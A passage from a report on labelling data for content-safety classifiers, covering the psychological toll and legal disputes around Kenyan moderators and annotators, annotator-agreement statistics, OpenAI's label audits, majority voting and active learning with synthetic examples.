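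Clinicians have examined a larger group in Nairobi, but its members moderated Facebook posts, mostly images and video. *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026) describes medical reports that former moderators submitted in a lawsuit against Meta and Sama. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, diagnosed more than 140 of them with severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), generalised anxiety disorder or major depression. Of those he evaluated, 81% had severe or extremely severe PTSD, with symptoms that lasted at least a year after they left the job. Kanyanya concluded that the work was the main cause.

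The 81% can't be generalised to all moderators, because people who join a lawsuit over psychological harm are more likely to be ill than colleagues who don't. Odongo also reports no comparison with similar workers in other jobs. Watching a killing may affect people differently from reading about one, so the rate among text annotators could be much lower. Even so, more than 140 diagnoses from one workplace are hard to dismiss, however many people worked there.

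Confidentiality agreements may make the harm worse and harder to study. Odongo reports that many moderators could not tell their families or therapists what they had seen.

### How working conditions could affect the labels

Poor working conditions could lead to poor labels in several ways. Neither Perrigo nor Odongo reports how often annotators chose the wrong label, so we can only infer how the conditions affected OpenAI's classifier.

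A rushed annotator notices slurs and gore before the context that makes them acceptable. OpenAI's level 0 depends on that context, which may be a single sentence at the end of a long passage. Haste would therefore lead annotators to mark many news reports and histories as harmful. Classifiers tolerate random mistakes fairly well, because these partly cancel out over thousands of examples, but if annotators regularly mark quoted slurs as hate, the classifier learns to do the same. Haste can also cause the opposite error, when an annotator skims a passage and misses a threat near the end.

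Targets can discourage careful work even when they reward accuracy. If Sama measured accuracy by whether the quality analyst agreed, an agent could earn more by guessing the analyst's choice than by applying the written rule. The whole team would then repeat an analyst's misreading and still score well on accuracy. Paying partly for speed also discourages annotators from spending time on hard passages. An annotator who stopped to ask a question, as one did about the story with ambiguous consent, had less time for the rest of the day's passages. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* includes testimony that moderators lost bonuses for missing their metrics even when the content was complex and unclear.

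Facebook's moderators in Nairobi worked to a stricter limit. Sama first expected a decision within 70 seconds, then cut this to 50. Odongo writes that such targets increase the risk of errors. This is likely, but Odongo gives no error rates from before and after the change.

Distress could bias labels in either direction. Some annotators may skim the worst passages to protect themselves and miss details that determine the severity level. Others may get used to the material and stop seeing it as extreme. This second effect would matter most for V2, OpenAI's label for extremely graphic violence. A developer could test for it by giving annotators the same passages in their first week and again after several months.

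Turnover is a problem because written instructions never cover everything. Annotators learn how to label ambiguous passages from earlier answers, and they take that knowledge with them when they leave. Sama broke up the OpenAI teams within weeks, so if OpenAI later revised a category, it could not easily consult the people who had applied the old one.

### Other ways to organise the work

Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models for businesses, used its own annotators and specialist outside firms to label safety data for post-training, according to its paper *Command A* (2025). These labellers were trained specifically in Cohere's safety categories and tasks, and Cohere combined their labels with automated ones. The paper adds that close contact with the internal annotators has extra benefits because the data can be distressing.

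Annotators employed directly can put questions to the people who wrote the categories, and the developer can see when someone is struggling. OpenAI, by contrast, relied on its "previous understanding" of what Sama provided. Cohere gives no figures for its annotators' pay, daily workload or turnover, and does not say how the labelling was divided between staff and vendors. Its account is evidence that another arrangement exists, but not that annotators are better off under it. The labels also had a different purpose from some of Sama's. For pretraining, Cohere blocked websites known for sexual content or child sexual exploitation and used a general quality classifier that also removed sexual content. It does not say whether people labelled examples for that classifier.

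Limits on exposure spread the reading over more people without reducing the total. If each annotator spends half as long on graphic text, the developer needs twice as many annotators for the same number of labels. This could still be worthwhile if harm builds up with repeated exposure, as the psychologist Odongo interviewed believes. Limits are simple to write into a contract, but they only help if somebody enforces them. OpenAI believed Sama had a limit, yet the workers still describe these conditions.

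Opt-outs have a similar weakness, because workers can freely use a right to opt out, like the one in GPT-4's system card, only if they keep their pay and can move to other work. A bonus for labelling explicit material compensates workers, but it also means they lose money if they stop.

Of these measures, only a first pass by a language model reduces how much people have to read. If a model labelled the clearest 80% of passages, annotators would be left with the most ambiguous fifth, which take longer to label and make a high daily target even less realistic. Annotators would also need to read a sample of the passages the model had labelled to find its errors.

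### Standards and worker organisations

Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates employers on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, provides one of the few outside checks on a labelling company, Sama. Sama invited Fairwork to assess it in 2023 and first scored 0 out of 10, then 5 after changing or promising to change 24 policies. In the 2025 assessment its score fell to 3, partly because Fairwork could not confirm that Sama had kept seven of its promises.

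Workers told Fairwork that correcting rejected tasks and attending wellness sessions could fall outside paid hours. Workers who aren't paid for this time have a reason to skip the sessions and to avoid reopening doubtful labels, which could lower label quality. Sama responded by counting both as paid time. It also began setting daily targets from each team's average output, which is meant to keep them achievable within normal hours. But if everyone speeds up to meet the target, the average may rise, and the next target with it.

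In August 2025 Sama raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings, or about $238. That is 47% more in shillings than an agent's basic pay on the OpenAI project. In dollars it is almost the same as the total of about $240 that an agent received in 2021 from basic pay and the explicit-content bonus. Fairwork says the new salary is still below independent estimates of a living wage for a worker with dependants.

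Sama did not let Fairwork enter its offices or survey all staff for the assessment, so the researchers interviewed 32 workers they found through unions, other contacts and social media. Dissatisfied workers may have been more likely to respond. Fairwork also withheld points where it lacked sufficient evidence, so a missing point does not prove a failing.

Workers have also begun to organise. In May 2023, Mathenge was among 150 who voted to form the African Content Moderators Union, according to TIME. The Data Labelers Association, based in Nairobi, represents people who prepare training data. *New Report by AFP* puts its membership at 800 and describes plans for a code of conduct aimed at the large labelling platforms. 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* describes Michael Geoffrey Asia, who spent eight hours a day annotating pornography. Workers in Kenya were therefore still labelling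 this kind of content after Sama left the OpenAI project.

A Kenyan court ruling may make union rights easier to use. It lets outsourced workers join trade unions and benefit from collective agreements at the workplace, Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*. The ruling is not specific to annotators.

### Who is legally responsible

OpenAI told Perrigo that Sama was responsible for the workers' pay and mental health care. Former Facebook moderators have sued Meta in Kenya, and the courts there are now considering whether a technology company can leave those duties to its contractor.

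Toussaint Nothias of New York University reviews content moderators' lawsuits against Meta in Kenya up to March 2026. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Meta and Sama in May 2022 over issues including pay, mental health support and union busting. More than 180 other moderators sued in March 2023 after losing their jobs. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it was not based in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. One judge disagreed and called Meta the "true employer", partly because the moderators worked in its software. The same argument could apply to an AI developer whose contractors label text in the developer's own system. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed both cases to go to trial.

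Progress since then has been slow. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reports that in April the labour court ordered a Meta director and several others to be cross-examined on their sworn statements. The court also refused Sama's request to dismiss Motaung's amended petition. Those decisions are procedural and do not establish whether the companies harmed anyone.

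*30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) describes a newer lawsuit that is closer to AI training. The 30 plaintiffs labelled data for Meta through Sama, including recordings from Meta's smart glasses. They allege that the material included sexual and violent content, some of it involving children, and that they had not agreed to such work. If so, Sama's withdrawal from content moderation in 2023 did not end its employees' exposure. A document filed with the court shows a seven-hour schedule with 46 minutes of breaks and 28 minutes for well-being. By January 2026, the working day had grown to 8 hours and 26 minutes, and the break had shrunk to 30 minutes.

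Many such jobs have since gone. In April 2026 Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi because it had lost its Meta contract (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026).

Kenya has no law specifically on data annotation, according to AFP, and accounts differ on what a proposed outsourcing law would do. Fairwork warns that the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill 2024 could limit outsourcing firms' liability for labour violations. TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* describes it as making those firms answerable to their workers. Nderi (2025), in *Tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights*, reports that a group of tech workers has asked the High Court to rule the bill's passage through the Senate unconstitutional. The workers attribute the bill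 to lobbying by technology companies after the moderators' lawsuits. An important question for annotators is whether they could still sue the client as well as the contractor. In November 2026 the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, called for compensation for data workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing. It objects that workers currently have to pursue a contractor because they cannot pursue the company that benefits from their work, as Ngugi (2026) explains in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*.

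## Measuring agreement between annotators and correcting the labels

Developers check labels by giving the same passages to two or more annotators and comparing the answers. They usually do this for only part of the data, because a second reading takes as much work as labelling a new passage. For *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, two annotators labelled the same 500 prompts and agreed 94% of the time on whether a prompt was harmful. Each of the other 10,254 prompts then went to just one annotator. For *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026), which covers song lyrics, four annotators all labelled the same 158 segments, and a single annotator labelled each of the other 2,238.

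Agreement is measured on a sample, and the figure holds for the rest of the data only if annotators are just as careful when nobody is comparing their answers.

### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of passages to which two annotators gave the same label. It is easy to misread when a category is rare. Suppose two annotators read 1,000 passages and each flags 20 as hateful, but only 10 passages are flagged by both. They agree on 98% of the passages, even though each flagged only half of the passages the other did.

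| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A does not flag | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Annotators A and B agree on 980 of 1,000 passages, or 98%. But neither of them flagged 970 of those passages, most of which were probably easy. Of the 30 passages that at least one of them flagged, they agree on only 10. If B had flagged nothing, the two would still have agreed 98% of the time.

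Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement. Pe is the agreement expected if each annotator flagged passages at random but at their actual rate. In the example, the probability that both flag a given passage is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and the probability that neither does is 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604, so Pe is their sum, 0.9608. Kappa is then 0.0192 / 0.0392, or about 0.49. If annotator B flagged nothing, kappa would be 0.

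Krippendorff's alpha is instead calculated from disagreement, as 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled at random. In the example, alpha is also 0.49. Researchers often prefer it because it works with any number of annotators and with passages that some annotators skipped.

Alpha can also treat partial disagreements as less serious than opposite answers. *Explain the Flag* (2026), which collected labels for possible hate speech in three languages, coded "no" as 0, "unsure" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. Alpha for such numbers squares the difference between two labels, so a disagreement between "no" and "unsure" counts a quarter as much as one between "no" and "yes". A developer could treat severity levels the same way if they form a single scale. OpenAI's violence levels don't, because V1 covers threats and V2 covers gore.

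Many papers call a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and one of 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Landis and Koch proposed these bands in 1977 as a matter of opinion, and the bands don't account for how rare the category is.

### How rarity affects kappa

Suppose instead that half the passages in the sample were hateful, and that each annotator flagged 500, with 490 in common. They would again agree on 98% of passages, but kappa would be 0.96 instead of 0.49. Kappas are therefore hard to compare unless the samples have similar base rates.

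In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), three annotators used the same instructions to label two sets of Reddit posts as toxic or not. On posts from communities devoted to arguing about AI, where toxicity is common, their Fleiss' kappa was 0.69. On posts from general AI communities, they agreed 97.7% of the time, but toxic posts were so rare that the researchers considered kappa too unstable to report. When a sample contains only a handful of toxic posts, changing one label can change kappa a lot.

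The number of labels also affects kappa. The two *SalamahBench* annotators had a kappa of 0.82 when deciding whether a prompt was harmful. They agreed less often (91%) when choosing the final label from 12 options, but kappa was higher, at 0.89, because they were less likely to match by chance. The published figures imply a chance agreement of about 20% for the final label, compared with 69% for the yes-or-no question.

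Some statisticians regard kappa's sensitivity to how rare a label is as a defect. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, describe three evaluators who recorded whether each of 57 clinical trials had randomised individuals or whole communities. The evaluators agreed 84% of the time, yet kappa was 0.04 because they had classified nearly every trial as randomising individuals. Zec and colleagues recommend always using Gwet's AC1, a different statistic, which was 0.88 for the same data.

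AC1 is a poor choice for a content filter. It estimates chance agreement differently from kappa, and for the two annotators who agreed on 10 of 30 flagged passages it is 0.98, the same as it would be if B had flagged nothing. A reviewer of clinical trials may care equally about both kinds of trial, but a filter's developer pays annotators to find the rare passages, and a statistic that stays high when they find none is of little use. *Measuring agreement among several raters* recommends the safer approach of calculating kappa for each category and checking each value separately.

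Kappa can be fairly high even for a rare category. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators agreed more than 97% of the time about both adult content and scams, which implies that both were uncommon. Average kappa was 0.71 for adult content and 0.25 for scams, so people apparently recognise adult content much more reliably. Sorting text into hateful, merely offensive and neutral had a kappa of 0.50 and was harder than spotting adult content.

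### Experts, students and crowd workers

Published figures for annotator agreement on harmful text vary widely. Mendu and colleagues, whose Microsoft scheme separates discussing harm from promoting it, had two in-house experts label 491 web pages. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared the decisions of automated filters with those of two linguistics students on 500 sentences. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, recruited 34 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label 1,000 posts about the 2024 US election.

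| Study | Annotators | Question | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mendu and colleagues | Two experts, each with over five years' experience | Safe, Topical or Toxic, for five harms | Not reported | Alpha 0.77 |
| Stranisci and colleagues | Two students | Would you remove this? | 85% | Kappa 0.46 |
| Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues | Crowd workers | Is this hate speech? | 91% | Kappa 0.32 |

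The crowd workers had higher raw agreement than the students but a lower kappa, mostly because the content they were flagging was rarer, which makes chance agreement more likely. The published figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement between the students and 87% between crowd workers, as expected if each student removed about one sentence in six and each crowd worker flagged about 7% of posts. Similarly, workers within the election study agreed less often about conspiracy theories (83%) than about hate speech, but the kappa for conspiracy theories was higher, at 0.43, because they were more common.

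The experts had several advantages. Mendu and colleagues chose pages so that every type of harm was well represented, which makes a high alpha easier to reach than on ordinary web pages, where 2% to 4% are Toxic. The experts also had detailed definitions and discussed the pages they disagreed about to refine the guidelines. Mendu and colleagues do not make clear whether they measured the 0.77 before or after those discussions. If they measured it after, it overstates how well two people working alone would agree.

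Stranisci and colleagues gave the students a harder sample, deliberately including many sentences on which automated systems disagreed. They also asked a more open question, about removal, with no rule to apply, so a low kappa is unsurprising. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a similar figure, 0.55, for prompts that an existing safety classifier had got wrong. The annotators' combined labels were still better for training than the prompts' original labels, so labels with a moderate kappa on borderline text can be useful.

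The crowd workers took an average of 28 seconds to answer five questions about each post. Their definition of hate speech was also hard to apply, because it covered both hostility based on identity and false statements that damage a person's reputation. To identify such false statements, a worker would have to know whether a claim about a politician, for example, was true.

High agreement doesn't prove that labels are right, either. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues had six language models label the posts using the same definitions. On hate speech, the models agreed with one another much more than people did, with an average kappa of 0.62, but their agreement with the workers' majority answer was only 0.28 to 0.46. Kappa can't show whether the models are right and the workers wrong, or whether the models share a mistake.

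### How OpenAI audits its labels

According to Markov and colleagues, OpenAI has internal auditors relabel selected passages and treats the auditors' labels as correct.

Correcting the labels begins with regular calibration sessions, where OpenAI clarifies the instructions and reviews cases on which the external annotators and the auditors disagreed. Resolving a disagreement about one passage can settle how annotators label similar ones.

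OpenAI also audits each category separately. Calculating accuracy, the share of labels that are right, on a relabelled random sample is almost meaningless for rare categories. Only 0.017% of the user prompts that OpenAI sampled contained hateful threats, or about one in 5,900. An annotator who never applied this label would be right 99.98% of the time and would miss every threat.

The auditors take 10 random passages that annotators labelled as belonging to the category, and 10 that the current classifier gives a probability above 50% of belonging to it. The first ten show how often annotators flag harmless text. The second ten are likely to include passages that annotators missed. OpenAI combines the results into an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which does not count the harmless passages that everybody labelled correctly.

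Suppose the category is violence, and the auditor agrees with 8 of the 10 violent labels. The auditor also considers 8 of the 10 high-scoring passages violent, but the annotators had marked only 4 of those 8 and neither of the other 2. The annotators therefore made 12 correct flags, 2 wrong flags and 4 omissions. Their precision is 12/14 (86%), their recall is 12/16 (75%), and their F1 is 24/30 (0.80). An F1 this far below 1, with more omissions than wrong flags, suggests that the annotators are reading the rule too narrowly, and OpenAI can retrain them on that category.

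F1 and kappa converge as a category becomes rarer. For the two annotators who each flagged 20 passages, F1 is 0.50 and kappa is 0.49.

Twenty passages are enough to reveal a serious problem but too few to measure quality precisely. If the auditor in the example had rejected just one of the annotators' 12 correct flags, F1 would have fallen from 0.80 to 0.76. Recall is also probably overstated, because the auditors look for omissions only in text the classifier has marked as suspect, so they won't find a coded insult that both the annotators and the classifier missed.

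OpenAI also checks the whole training set for individual labelling mistakes. It splits the set into two parts, trains a separate model on each, and has each model score the part it was not trained on, because a model can memorise the labels it learned from, including wrong ones. Where a model's prediction contradicts a label, OpenAI marks the passage as suspect.

Many of the suspect labels will be correct, because the models that flag them also make mistakes. Auditors check a random sample, and if more than 30% are wrong, annotators relabel all the suspect passages. If there were 2,000 suspect labels and auditors found 35 errors in a sample of 100, relabelling them all would correct roughly 700. If auditors found only 25 errors, the rule would not require relabelling, and about 500 wrong labels could stay in the data.

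This method finds scattered errors much better than consistent ones. If annotators regularly mark quoted slurs as hate, both halves of the data will contain the mistake, both models will learn it, and their predictions will match the wrong labels. Only the auditors or a calibration session could catch this kind of error.

Many public datasets have had much less checking. Wang and colleagues surveyed 135 hate speech datasets and found that 69 had no clear account of quality control. The creators of 24 held meetings to discuss labels, but only 10 explicitly mentioned using those discussions to improve the guidelines.

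### Errors and differences of opinion

In an audit, any label that differs from the auditor's counts as an error, and some of these labels are clearly wrong. When Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues first opened their task to crowd workers without strict entry requirements, some workers answered "true" to everything or "false" to everything. This stopped once the researchers accepted only workers with a good record.

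Other disagreements are harder to call mistakes. The students in Stranisci and colleagues' study recorded what harm could follow from keeping or removing a sentence. They marked 41 sentences for removal for presenting sex workers as commodities, and 22 for keeping because removal would make sex workers less visible. Both groups included advertisements for sexual services. Either decision about such an advertisement is defensible, and reading it more carefully would not settle the disagreement.

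The most direct way for a developer to separate the two kinds of disagreement is to ask annotators for their reasons. The answers can show that annotators overlooked a rule or found it unclear, and the developer can fix either problem. If annotators understand the rule but reject the value behind it, more training may make them comply without changing their minds.

The developer can also give annotators the same passages again a few weeks later. Annotators who keep changing their answers are probably guessing, while those who consistently disagree with a colleague are more likely to hold a different view. If the annotators who disagree share a background, the cause is probably not carelessness.

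### Annotators inside and outside the targeted group

The best-known early work on this last possibility is *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), in which Sap and colleagues drew attention to the treatment of African American English. Annotators who don't know the dialect, or don't know that a group has reclaimed a slur, can mark friendly text as abusive. A classifier trained on their labels then learns to do the same. Later researchers cite the paper as showing how detectors meant to protect minorities can silence them.

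In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of annotators' backgrounds more directly. They took 2,520 machine-written posts about eight groups, including Black people, Muslims and women, and made further versions by adding invented conversations around posts, which gave 6,822 items in total. Six Americans, three of them members of the group discussed, rated how toxic each item would be to that group on a scale from 1 to 5.

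Group members and outsiders reached different verdicts on 27.5% of the items. When they disagreed, outsiders were more often the ones who called the post toxic, especially if it was about women, Jewish people, LGBTQ+ people or Black people. But for posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that Asian annotators saw. A developer therefore can't correct for these differences just by making the filter stricter or more lenient.

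Identity explains only part of the 27.5%. Alpha was between 0.30 and 0.47 depending on the group, so individuals disagreed a good deal, and any two sets of three people would have disagreed on some items. Suvarna and colleagues still found statistically significant differences between the two sides' ratings. Their posts were machine-written and all mentioned one of the groups, so the share of disputed passages in an ordinary web corpus would be much smaller.

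Suvarna and colleagues also compared existing toxicity detectors, including OpenAI's moderation service, with group members' labels. The detectors matched those labels 63.6% of the time on average. About 40% of the items were toxic, so a detector that called everything harmless would have scored about 60%. A classifier they trained on group members' labels did better than all the existing detectors. They tested it against labels from the same kind of annotator, so the result shows that a classifier can learn a group's view, but not that the group's view should decide what a filter removes.

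Evidence on politics is weaker. In the election study by Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, annotators further to the right were somewhat more likely to label posts as hate speech, with a correlation of about 0.14. But the roughly 3,000 answers came from only 34 people, three of them Republicans, so the habits of a few individuals could explain the result.

### Cultural values

In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) looked for differences between cultures in existing safety data. Their search produced 1,062 candidate records, but only eight datasets recorded both raters' demographics and where they came from. Two of the eight contain images, and the other six contain text or conversations with chatbots.

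The researchers used a map based on the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, to assign each rater to a cultural zone. They then tested whether the zone helped to predict ratings after allowing for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. It did in six of the eight datasets, but in those six it accounted on average for only about 5% of the remaining variation between raters. Two people from the same zone can therefore still differ greatly.

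A small average effect can hide strong disagreement about particular passages. Saakyan and colleagues sorted countries into four groups by their values and looked for items that people in one group would probably consider unsafe and people in the others safe. These made up roughly 10% of items in most datasets. One was a post congratulating Uganda on resisting homosexuality. Of the raters from secular countries that put a high value on self-expression, 11 of 15 called it harmful, compared with 1 of 5 from secular countries that put more weight on economic and physical security.

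The 10% is a rough estimate because a group could be counted with as few as three raters, who may not represent half a continent. When the researchers required stronger evidence, the share fell to about 3%. Even 3% matters to a developer who hires all annotators in one country, because the developer would never see that these passages are disputed.

### What a majority vote discards

Most developers need a single label for each passage. The most common way to get one is a majority vote, which the creators of 48 of the 135 datasets in Wang and colleagues' survey used. Others brought in more annotators (27), discarded passages on which annotators disagreed (9) or settled disputes in meetings (8).

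Voting works well against random mistakes. If three annotators each have an 80% chance of labelling a passage correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. With five annotators this rises to 94%. The benefit disappears when annotators make the same mistake for the same reason, such as a badly written rule.

Voting can also increase errors on text that most people fail to recognise. Suppose 100 of 10,000 passages contain coded hate, and each annotator notices it 40% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of harmless passages. If annotators work independently, the expected results are as follows.

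| Rule for labelling a passage as hateful | Hateful passages found, of 100 | Harmless passages wrongly labelled |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator decides | 40 | 99 |
| At least two of three flag it | 35 | 3 |
| At least one of three flags it | 78 | 294 |

The majority vote nearly eliminates wrong flags but finds fewer hateful passages than a single annotator. Labelling a passage hateful if any annotator flags it finds twice as many as a single annotator but produces 294 wrong labels. Some datasets in the survey use a rule of this kind, either breaking ties in favour of "hateful" or setting a different number of votes. A developer could also send every passage with one flag to a second reader, which in this example would mean rereading about 370 passages instead of all 10,000.

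A vote also discards how far the annotators agreed, which no later step can recover. A passage with three votes against two gets the same label as one with five against none. In *Explain the Flag*, at least one annotator answered "yes" and another "no" on 29% of the English tweets, 22% of the Greek and 10% of the French. A classifier trained on the resulting single labels cannot tell the disputed tweets from the clear ones.

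The result can depend on which raters took part. Of the 20 raters counted above for the post about Uganda, 12 called it harmful, so a majority vote would mark it as harmful. But 15 of the 20 came from the first set of countries. If ten had come from each set, and each set had called the post harmful at the same rate as before, the overall share would have been about 47% and a majority vote would have marked it as not harmful.

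Discarding disputed passages doesn't solve this problem, because the classifier then trains only on easy examples, while a real corpus also contains hard ones. If the developer also drops disputed passages from the test set, the classifier's measured performance will be better than its performance on the real corpus.

### One rule for all or the spread of answers

The practical reason for using a single rule is that a filter has to either keep or remove each document. Prescriptive instructions suit filtering better than descriptive ones for the same reason. Markov and colleagues add that annotators left to their own judgement produce inconsistent labels, which confuse the classifier.

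Wang and colleagues object to treating the majority answer as the truth. Majority voting relies on the assumptions that a correct answer exists, that the developer wants it, and that most annotators will find it. These assumptions are reasonable when the question is whether a story describes a sexual act, but much less so when it is whether a joke demeans a group to which none of the annotators belong.

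Alternatively, the developer can keep the spread of answers by training the classifier to predict either the share of annotators who object, as Jigsaw did for Perspective, or each group's answer separately. The first method is simpler but doesn't show who objected. A share of 40% could mean that opinion is divided within every group, or that almost everyone in one group objects and the rest see nothing wrong. Separate predictions avoid this ambiguity, but the developer must then decide whose objection is enough to remove a document. With either method, the developer still has to choose a rule for removing documents, but the choice comes later and is visible.

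It also requires far more reading. One of the text datasets that Saakyan and colleagues analysed has about 30 ratings per item. At that rate, Sama's teams would have had to read passages hundreds of thousands of times to label the tens of thousands they handled for OpenAI, and many of those passages described graphic abuse. Recruiting annotators from targeted groups would also mean asking people to read a great deal of hatred directed at themselves. Saakyan and colleagues add that collecting more personal details about raters raises privacy concerns.

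A mixed approach avoids much of this cost. For clear-cut material, such as explicit pornography or direct threats, one written rule and a few annotators are probably enough. For text about particular groups, where annotators' backgrounds affect their answers more, a developer can collect a wider range of opinions on a sample before settling the rule.

Whichever method a developer chooses, storing every annotator's answer along with the final label takes almost no extra effort. Others can then count the votes differently, or check whether one group's objections were regularly outvoted. That check also requires knowing who the annotators were. Wang and colleagues surveyed 135 datasets and found that the creators of 78 reported nothing about their annotators.

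## Training the classifier: which passages to label and who supplies the labels

A classifier needs examples of everything it is supposed to find, but the worst kinds of text are so rare that annotators who read passages at random hardly ever see them. Markov and colleagues measured this on text from OpenAI's services by comparing randomly drawn passages with passages that the current version of their classifier had helped choose.

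| Label | Drawn at random | Chosen with the classifier's help |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 1.49% | 25.53% |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% |
| Hateful | 0.17% | 3.09% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Hateful threats (H2) | 0.03% | 0.67% |
| Any undesired label | 3.4% | About 40% |

Hateful threats made up about 0.03% of the randomly drawn passages and 0.67% of those chosen with the classifier's help. At those rates, annotators would have to read about 3.3 million random passages to find 1,000 hateful threats, or about 150,000 chosen with the classifier. The gain for this category is uncertain because each method supplied only about 6,000 passages, which included about two hateful threats in the random sample and 40 in the other. Sexual content and violence were common enough for a firmer comparison. The classifier's choices contained 17 times as much sexual content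 and 21 times as much violence as the random sample.

### The active learning loop

Researchers call this method active learning. OpenAI's version repeats six steps:

1. The current classifier scores a large random batch of passages, in which OpenAI has masked personal information.
2. OpenAI draws some passages from the batch at random.
3. For each category, it draws some passages that score above a threshold.
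4. It also draws passages that score close to 0.5, where the classifier is least certain.
5. Annotators label all the passages drawn.
6. OpenAI adds the labels to the training set and trains a new classifier, which scores the next batch.

Passages that the classifier scores highly supply most of the harmful examples, along with harmless text that it scores highly by mistake. Passages with uncertain scores help train it to separate one category from another. Randomly drawn passages keep part of the training set similar to real traffic.

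Before labelling, OpenAI also evens out the mix of passages by making each kind's share proportional to the square root of its count. If one kind outnumbers another by 100 to 1, this reduces the ratio to 10 to 1.

Markov and colleagues started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran the loop three times. Each time they scored 500,000 passages and had about 2,000 of them labelled. In every category, the classifier improved more than one trained on randomly chosen passages.

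The loop is poor at finding harmful text that the classifier scores low. Suppose 50 of the 500,000 passages contain a coded slur that scores near zero. Only the random draw can select them. If a third of the 2,000 passages are drawn at random, annotators can expect to see one of the 50 about once every 15 rounds. The classifier keeps improving on the kinds of hate it already detects, so its results may improve even though it still misses the slur. A developer has to look for such text in other ways. OpenAI, for instance, has staff probe each new version for weaknesses before release.

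Active learning also makes the annotators' work harder. In a shift of 250 passages, the upper end of what Sama's workers reported, an annotator would read eight or nine harmful passages if they were selected at random, but about 100 if they were selected as in OpenAI's sample.

Active learning helps less when harmful text is already common in the pool. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, studied hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. They first used a language model to select the 25,974 comments that discussed immigration from a set of 277,902. A second model classified about a fifth of the selected comments as hostile. None of the four active learning methods they then tried reliably beat random samples of the same size, because the first step had already filtered out most of the irrelevant comments.

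### Synthetic examples

Active learning needs a working classifier to start from, and OpenAI had trouble finding public examples of self-harm and graphic violence to train one. It therefore had GPT-3 write some, using templates that varied the narrator, the type of text and the quality of the writing. Some categories were still short of examples after several rounds of active learning. For these, OpenAI gave a model real examples to imitate and sent the results to annotators.

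OpenAI also used synthetic text to correct early versions of its classifier, which scored the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. Staff wrote sentence templates that call a subject selfish or foolish, then filled in either a group of people or an object such as a black blanket. Sentences about people counted as hateful and sentences about objects as safe. Neither the insult nor the word "black" alone predicted the label, so the classifier had to learn the combination.

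The next table shows how training on 69,000 such curated examples affected the classifier's average precision, and how adding 60,000 labelled passages from OpenAI's real traffic changed it further. Average precision summarises precision at every level of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores roughly the category's base rate.

| Category | About 90,000 public examples | With synthetic examples added | With real traffic added too |
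|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Sexual | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |

The synthetic examples helped most with hate, which the templates were designed for. The classifier got worse at detecting graphic violence, possibly because thousands of short sentences about other subjects diluted the few graphic passages. The labelled traffic improved results more than the synthetic examples did in every category shown.

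In another test, adding synthetic text with unchecked labels made the classifier worse. OpenAI generated twice as many examples as it had in its labelled training set and labelled each one according to its prompt. If the prompt requested harmful text, the result counted as harmful, even if the model had written something mild. Earlier studies had found that such data helped, but those studies had few real labels. Markov and colleagues suspect that the labelling errors outweigh the benefit once a developer has a large, accurate training set.

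Model-written abuse can also be repetitive. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *So let's replace this phrase with insult*, compared it with a human dataset of toxic sentences. The most common swear word in the human data appeared 6,080 times, while the most common one in one model's output appeared more than 15,000 times. They then trained models to rewrite toxic sentences politely, and those trained on synthetic versions of the same dataset scored 5% to 11% lower than one trained on the human sentences. A filter trained on such text could miss less common insults, although this experiment tested rewriting, not filtering.

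### Why public labels transfer badly

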